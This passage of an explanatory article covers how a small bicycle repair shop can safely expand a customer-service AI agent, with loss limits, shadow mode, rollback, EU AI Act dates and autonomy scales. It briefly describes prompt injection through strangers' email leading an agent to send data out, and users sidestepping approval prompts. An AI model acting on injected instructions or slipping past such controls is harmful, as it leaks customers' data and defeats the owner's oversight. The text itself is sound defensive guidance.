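| The worst-case loss exceeds the agreed sum | The limits on vouchers, refunds and the model add up to more than $1,000 in four weeks | The owner agreed to risk $1,000 and may not be able to afford more |
| The agent gains an irreversible action | The owner could not undo a new tool's effect on the next working day | Alerts and off switches come too late |
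| Harm reaches people who did not agree to it | A customer or outsider suffers a loss that the shop cannot make good | The trial is no longer low-stakes |
| Private data meets untrusted input and outward action | A new tool can read more than the sender's own records, or write to an address that is not on record | A stranger's email could make the agent send data out |
| The agent does more than anyone reviews | Nobody reads the week's sample, or the number of tasks has doubled since the last review | A fault affects more people before someone sees it |
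| The model or a tool changes | A version number differs from the one in the last copy of the settings | The old record may not apply |
| Other people depend on the service | With the agent off, staff cannot answer a day's email by the next evening | Nobody wants to use the off switch |
| The work enters a legally regulated field | A new task appears on a list of regulated uses | The law may demand more than the shop's own rules |

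The thresholds are choices for this shop, and another owner could reasonably set them elsewhere.

Two published proposals have shorter lists. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) advises organisations to repeat their risk assessment when an agent's capabilities, tools or context of use change. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, and that lapse when the agent's model, tools or surroundings change. Either rule would apply if the agent were given a new refund tool. Neither mentions growth in traffic, which can make safeguards inadequate even if the agent doesn't change.

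Suppose the agent mishandles 1% of its tasks and the owner reviews 30 of them at random each week. The owner has about a 26% chance of seeing at least one error each week, so finding the fault takes almost four weeks on average. At 300 tasks a week, the fault affects about 12 customers in that time. With five branches and 1,500 tasks a week, the owner would find the fault just as quickly by reviewing 30 tasks, but it would affect about 58 customers in that time.

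Growth also makes the agent harder to switch off. When the shop turns it off, customers' email goes to the ordinary inbox for someone to answer by hand. At 300 tasks a week and three minutes an email, a day's email takes about two hours, which someone can fit in. At 1,500 tasks a week, it takes nearly 11 hours. The owner may then keep a faulty agent running rather than leave 200 customers without a reply. Switching the agent off for one ordinary day each month would show whether the shop can still manage without it.

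A supplier may change a model without changing anything in the owner's settings. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends watching for shifts in how often an agent uses each tool, and testing it again when the pattern changes. If the shop's agent normally issues five vouchers a week and suddenly tries to issue 25, the weekly limit blocks the last 15, and the refused requests in the log are an early sign of a change. When the owner knows about a new model in advance, they can run the tests before the change. The company described in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) runs its full set of tests before any change of model.

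### Regulated uses and the current EU dates

In the European Union, the AI Act places extra duties on uses it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. These duties will apply later than lawmakers first planned. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 set two new dates:

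- 2 December 2027 for uses in listed fields, including recruitment, the management of workers, credit, education and critical infrastructure
- 2 August 2028 for AI systems in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, toys and lifts

The dates are fixed, so a delay in publishing technical standards won't postpone them again. A high-risk system already in use before its date falls under the Act only if someone significantly changes its design afterwards. An upgrade that a company regards as routine could therefore bring an old agent under the Act.

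Answering questions about bicycle repairs isn't on the list, but the agent's work may well be if the owner later lets it assign mechanics' shifts or decide which customers may pay in instalments. An agent that recruited staff in the EU, as Luna did in San Francisco, would be in one of the listed fields.

The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026, whatever the system's risk class. Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The duty falls on the system's provider, which, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), includes an organisation that develops a chatbot under its own brand. A shop in the EU with its own agent would therefore probably have to include the line about the agent in every email. The amendment on EUR-Lex lets national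 authorities advise small companies in particular, so an owner who is unsure can ask them.

Checking the list only when a date approaches would defeat the purpose of the trigger, because unfairly rejecting a job applicant does the same harm in 2026 as in 2028.

### Refunds of up to $500

Suppose the owner now wants the agent to refund customers who are unhappy with a repair, up to $500 each. With the same assumptions as for vouchers, 20 an hour for 12 unattended hours, the worst-case loss without a limit is:

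$500 × 20 × 12 = $120,000

That is 25 times the $4,800 for vouchers. Over an unattended weekend of 36 hours, it would be $360,000. The shop would go bankrupt long before the total got that high, so the owner can't count its bank balance as a safeguard.

A weekly limit greatly reduces the possible loss, but it can't be lower than $500, or the tool couldn't issue the largest refund. At $500 a week, refunds could total $2,000 over four weeks. Adding $800 for vouchers and $200 for the model gives $3,000, three times what the owner agreed to risk. The first trigger therefore applies even at the lowest workable limit.

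The owner could accept the larger sum, or let the agent make only small refunds by itself and require a person's approval for larger ones. If the agent can refund up to $50 at a time and $100 a week, refunds add $400 over four weeks. Halving the voucher limit to $100 a week would then bring the total back to $1,000.

A refund is also harder to take back than a voucher, which the shop can cancel until the customer spends it. Several safeguards have to change before the agent handles any refunds:

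| Safeguard | Change for refunds |
|---|---|
| Written task | States which complaints justify a refund and which go to the owner |
| Sandbox | Gains a refund tool that moves no money |
| Credentials | The agent can ask the refund tool for a payment, but only the tool holds the key to the payment account |
| Hard limits | $50 each and $100 a week without approval; one refund per repair, never above the price paid, and only to the card that paid |
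| Undo | The tool holds each refund for 48 hours, longer than the longest unattended weekend |
| Approval gate | The owner sees the repair, the price, the complaint and any earlier refunds |
| Log | The owner reads every refund |
| Off switch | Also cancels refunds that the tool is holding |

The list of permitted destinations and the limits on email can stay as they are. The agent doesn't need a connection to the payment company, because the tool makes the payment.

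If the weekly limit fails, allowing refunds only for real repairs still limits the loss. Suppose customers paid for 60 repairs in the past two weeks at an average of $150, and older repairs do not qualify. A runaway agent could refund all 60 within three hours, but the loss would stop at $9,000. People who had never paid the shop would also have no reason to try for a refund, although the 60 customers still might.

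### The steps of an expansion

The owner should first stop all other changes and list what the agent can do now, compared with the settings at launch. Otherwise the refund tool may combine with a forgotten exception, such as permission to email anyone at a large public mail provider. The list also records the settings to restore if the expansion fails.

Next, the owner should write down what the agent must achieve. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) advises basing these criteria on many runs, or on the steps the agent took, because a single good answer proves little. For refunds, the owner might require that in 200 old complaints the agent never picks the wrong customer, never refunds more than the price paid, and agrees with the shop's original decision at least 190 times. The owner should also read the cases where the agent disagreed, because the shop may have made the wrong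 decision in some of them.

#### Running without effect

The agent can then run in what engineers call shadow mode, recording what it would have done while the person who now handles refunds still makes the decisions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with a trial on a fraction of users, where the new system's decisions take effect.

Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, call shadow mode the most important discipline in their 90-day plan for a small company's first agent. They allow 25 days for a prototype and shadow mode, 15 for real work with human approval, and five to decide whether to continue. This is a position paper, and nobody has tested the plan in a field study.

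The plan assumes that the task comes up often. If the repair shop gets five refund requests a week, it would get only about 18 in 25 days. Even if the agent handled all 18 correctly, its error rate could still be as high as 15%. Replaying the 200 old complaints would provide more evidence in less time. The weeks of shadow mode would then mainly help find problems that old records don't show, such as customers who answer a question with another question.

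Neither can show how people behave once complaining to the agent gets them money. The shadow agent also reads strangers' email, so the owner has to disable its ability to send anything. Otherwise, a prompt injection could do real harm during a test that was meant to have no effect.

#### Releasing to a small share

Large companies next send a small share of traffic to the new version, which engineers call a canary release. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* reports starting with 1% to 5% while watching figures such as the error rate and how often the agent passes a conversation to a person. The repair shop gets five refund requests a week, so 5% would be about one a month. The owner can instead limit the release by refund amount, for example by letting the agent make refunds of up to $20.

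Before that, the owner should approve every refund for a few weeks. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) considers a partial release sufficient for an agent that only reads and summarises, but suggests shadow mode or human approval for one that changes records. It also treats any change during the release as a new version that has to qualify again.

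#### Conditions for going back

The same paper says a partial release needs an explicit stop condition and someone with the authority to stop it. Without a stop condition, people can explain away each bad result. OpenAI's staff saw warnings for weeks before connecting them with the break-in at Hugging Face.

The shop could return all refunds to human approval if one goes to the wrong person, or if two in a week are refunds the owner would have refused. The deputy on weekend duty must be able to order this without reaching the owner. Where software can detect either condition, it should make the change automatically.

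*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) distinguishes three ways to roll back an agent, each suited to a different problem. If the agent pays a stranger, the owner can remove its refund tool at once. If it has begun to misread complaints, the owner can return it to shadow mode. If it makes mistakes only with expensive repairs, the owner can let it keep handling cheap ones.

None of these recovers money already sent, so the owner also needs a plan for repairing the damage. The plan might say, for example, whom to call at the payment company and what to tell a customer who received $200 by mistake.

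#### Widening one permission at a time

If the $20 refunds go well, the owner can raise the limit to $50 or add a second branch, but shouldn't do both in the same week, because a rise in complaints could then come from either change. Koch and Wellbrock recommend increasing autonomy only when controls become stronger. Making refunds automatic removes the approval step, so another control, such as the 48-hour hold, has to be in place first.

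Each step also requires recalculating the worst-case loss. Five branches with separate $100 weekly limits could lose $500 a week in total, just as five copies of the agent could together exceed one voucher limit.

### When to stay small

Automatic refunds may not be worth having. Handling five requests a week at three minutes each takes 13 hours a year, so that is the most time the owner could save. With a limit of $500 a week, an agent that made refunds by itself could lose up to $26,000 in a year, though the actual loss would probably be far lower.

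For one shop, it is better for the agent to look up the repair, draft the reply and prepare the refund, and for the owner to approve it. This arrangement can be permanent. Even a perfect record in shadow mode wouldn't justify automatic refunds, because their benefit would be small however reliable the agent was. With five branches and 25 requests a week, approval would take 65 hours a year, and automatic refunds of up to $50 might be worth the trouble.

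ExxonMobil has made similar decisions on a much larger scale. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the company's systems that are allowed to do less than they technically could. One finds gaps in drilling data, works out the cause and can start jobs to fill them. A person approves the consequential steps, because a badly run job could corrupt other data that depends on it. The second answers engineers' questions about oil and gas wells, drawing on about 20,000 field reports a year. It only gives advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is deep in a well.

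### Four scales of autonomy, readiness and risk

The ExxonMobil researchers turned this reasoning into two five-level scales, one for what an agent is capable of and another, the Allowed Autonomy Level, for what the organisation permits and is prepared to answer for. At A1 a person calls the agent for each small task, at A2 it gives advice, at A3 it acts under supervision, at A4 it pursues a goal within fixed limits, and at A5 it makes decisions under a general policy. Capability sets an upper limit, and a risk assessment determines how far below it the agent should stay, so a more capable model doesn't automatically gain permissions.

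Feng and colleagues base their scale on the role left to the user, who can be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work, an approver steps in only when the agent is blocked or needs consent, and an observer can only watch or switch the agent off. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. This suits a personal assistant, but in the repair shop the customer makes the request and the owner supervises, so the role depends on which of them counts as the user.

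*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) describes how to assess whether an agent is ready for deployment. Its five levels run from an experiment in a sandbox (0) to an agent that carries out approved workflows under continuous monitoring (4). An assessor scores 12 aspects of control, such as authority, memory and audit records. Software must enforce the controls for the riskiest aspects before the agent goes into production.

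ARC, the framework by Liu and colleagues, scores an agent's risk from 1 to 3 on 12 dimensions, including how sensitive its data is and how reversible its actions are. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest of three tiers, however low the other scores are, because averaging could hide one dangerous feature among eleven harmless ones.

A literal reading of the definitions gives these results, with the shop's owner as the user:

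| Agent | User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Readiness level, 0 to 4 (Sure) | Allowed autonomy, A1 to A5 (Zheng and colleagues) | Risk tier, 1 to 3 (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's agent, unattended overnight in a sandbox | Observer | 0 | A4 | 3 |
| The shop's agent, drafting replies that the owner edits and sends | Collaborator | 2 | A2 | 2 |
| The shop's agent, answering customers and issuing limited vouchers | Approver | 3 | A3 or A4 | 3 |
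| An agent that advises a doctor from patient records and cannot act | Operator or collaborator | 1 | A2 | 3 |

The sandboxed agent works without a person, so it automatically gets the top rating from ARC (high risk) and also from Feng and colleagues (full autonomy). But it can't affect anything real, so it is at the lowest readiness level in CAGE-1. The medical adviser has little autonomy but reads regulated data, and only ARC gives it the top rating.

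ARC's scores can also depend on who assigns them. Its written criteria give an agent with full authority to carry out transactions a 3 for authority and place it in the highest tier. Yet Liu and colleagues give their example of an agent that makes purchases and payments a 1, and it ends up in the middle tier. The criteria also give any public-facing agent a 3 for the scale of potential harm, but Liu and colleagues give assistants that answer customers' questions a 1. They call their scores illustrative and acknowledge that different people may score the same agent differently.

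Nobody has validated any of the four scales against what happened to real agents. Sure uses invented cases and proposes trying the framework on three to five agents. Feng and colleagues outline a test that gives an agent increasing human help until it reaches a target success rate, but they have not run it. Zheng and colleagues offer the most practical evidence because they describe two systems in use, but they work for the company that runs those systems and report no failure rates. They also leave to future work the question of how consistently people assign the levels. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, propose another four stages and also use an illustrative example.

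A basic validation would check whether several reviewers, given the same descriptions of agents, assigned them the same levels. A harder one would check whether agents at higher levels later caused more harm. Until someone validates the levels, they are mainly a convenient way to describe agents to colleagues. None of the level definitions includes a sum of money or a rate of action, so an agent that can lose $100 a week may share a level with one that can lose $100,000. The owner still has to calculate the worst-case loss.

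### Whether gates slow learning

Formal reviews take time, and people learn about agents mostly by using them. An employee who has to wait a month for permission to try an agent on a test calendar may use a personal account to connect one to the real calendar instead. The company would then have an agent with no limits, no log and no named person in charge.

Koch and Wellbrock warn that employees who fear replacement or surveillance may "create shadow practices". Their warning is more about fear than slow reviews, and they give no figures for either. The closest evidence is that many Claude Code users avoided repeated approval requests by writing very broad permissions. This shows that people evade a tedious check inside an approved product, but not how many would turn to an unapproved one.

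Liu and colleagues raise a related objection to their own framework, that a single high score could discourage valuable projects. They cite voice technology in Britain's National Health Service, which had high-risk features but improved efficiency. They reply that early warnings let developers add safeguards in time and that stricter rules will encourage better innovation in the long run. That may be true of a hospital system with a large budget, but a shop in the highest tier would face controls such as outside validation, which could easily cost more than the $1,000 its agent can lose.

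A better answer is very light rules for isolated trials. Sure accepts that a research prototype may not need the full set of documents. Koch and Wellbrock suggest describing an agent on one page, with its purpose, owner, permitted and forbidden actions, and shutdown procedure. The repair shop could let any employee try an agent without asking, provided the agent uses invented data, has no live passwords and can spend at most $50. The shop would start a review when the agent first handles a real customer record.

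This removes most of the reason to evade the rules, but only if the trial is really isolated. OpenAI and Anthropic both believed their test environments were isolated. Someone other than the enthusiastic employee should check the isolation before the trial starts.

Light rules also don't help with live trials, where owners learn the most about customers. The review of a live trial should take longer when the worst-case loss is larger. The owner could decide the same day about a tool that can lose $100, and take a month over one that can lose $10,000. The shop can also check whether its review is leading people to avoid it by recording how long each decision takes and checking its accounts for connected programs that nobody approved.

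### Uses that some would never hand over

According to Liu and colleagues, Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but that they might be justified in closed environments, where mistakes can't affect the outside world. They also point out that involving a person can make the result worse if the material is too complex for that person to follow.

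Others set limits by type of use. Koch and Wellbrock tell small companies to avoid using agents for dismissals, autonomous payments, safety control and employee monitoring. They leave open whether AI could later assist with some of these. Sure says some actions should never go to an agent but doesn't list them.

Making an agent more reliable can resolve objections about its errors, but not objections about a lack of accountability. If an agent shouldn't control a brake test because it makes mistakes, a sufficiently reliable agent would remove the objection. Better accuracy doesn't help when the objection is that an employee facing dismissal is entitled to question someone who can explain the decision and reverse it.

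Keeping a person involved isn't enough on its own. In Anthropic's study, people refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, and a manager who approves dismissals at that standard adds little beyond a signature. Koch and Wellbrock warn against using employees as "liability buffers" and say that reviewers need time, evidence and the authority to refuse. A rule that reserves a decision for people has to include those conditions.

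In the repair shop, the clearest case is the customer who asks whether she can ride home on a grinding brake, because no limit can cap the harm from a wrong answer. A mechanic should answer her, so the mail tool can hold replies to messages that mention brakes, and the agent can give her the shop's phone number.
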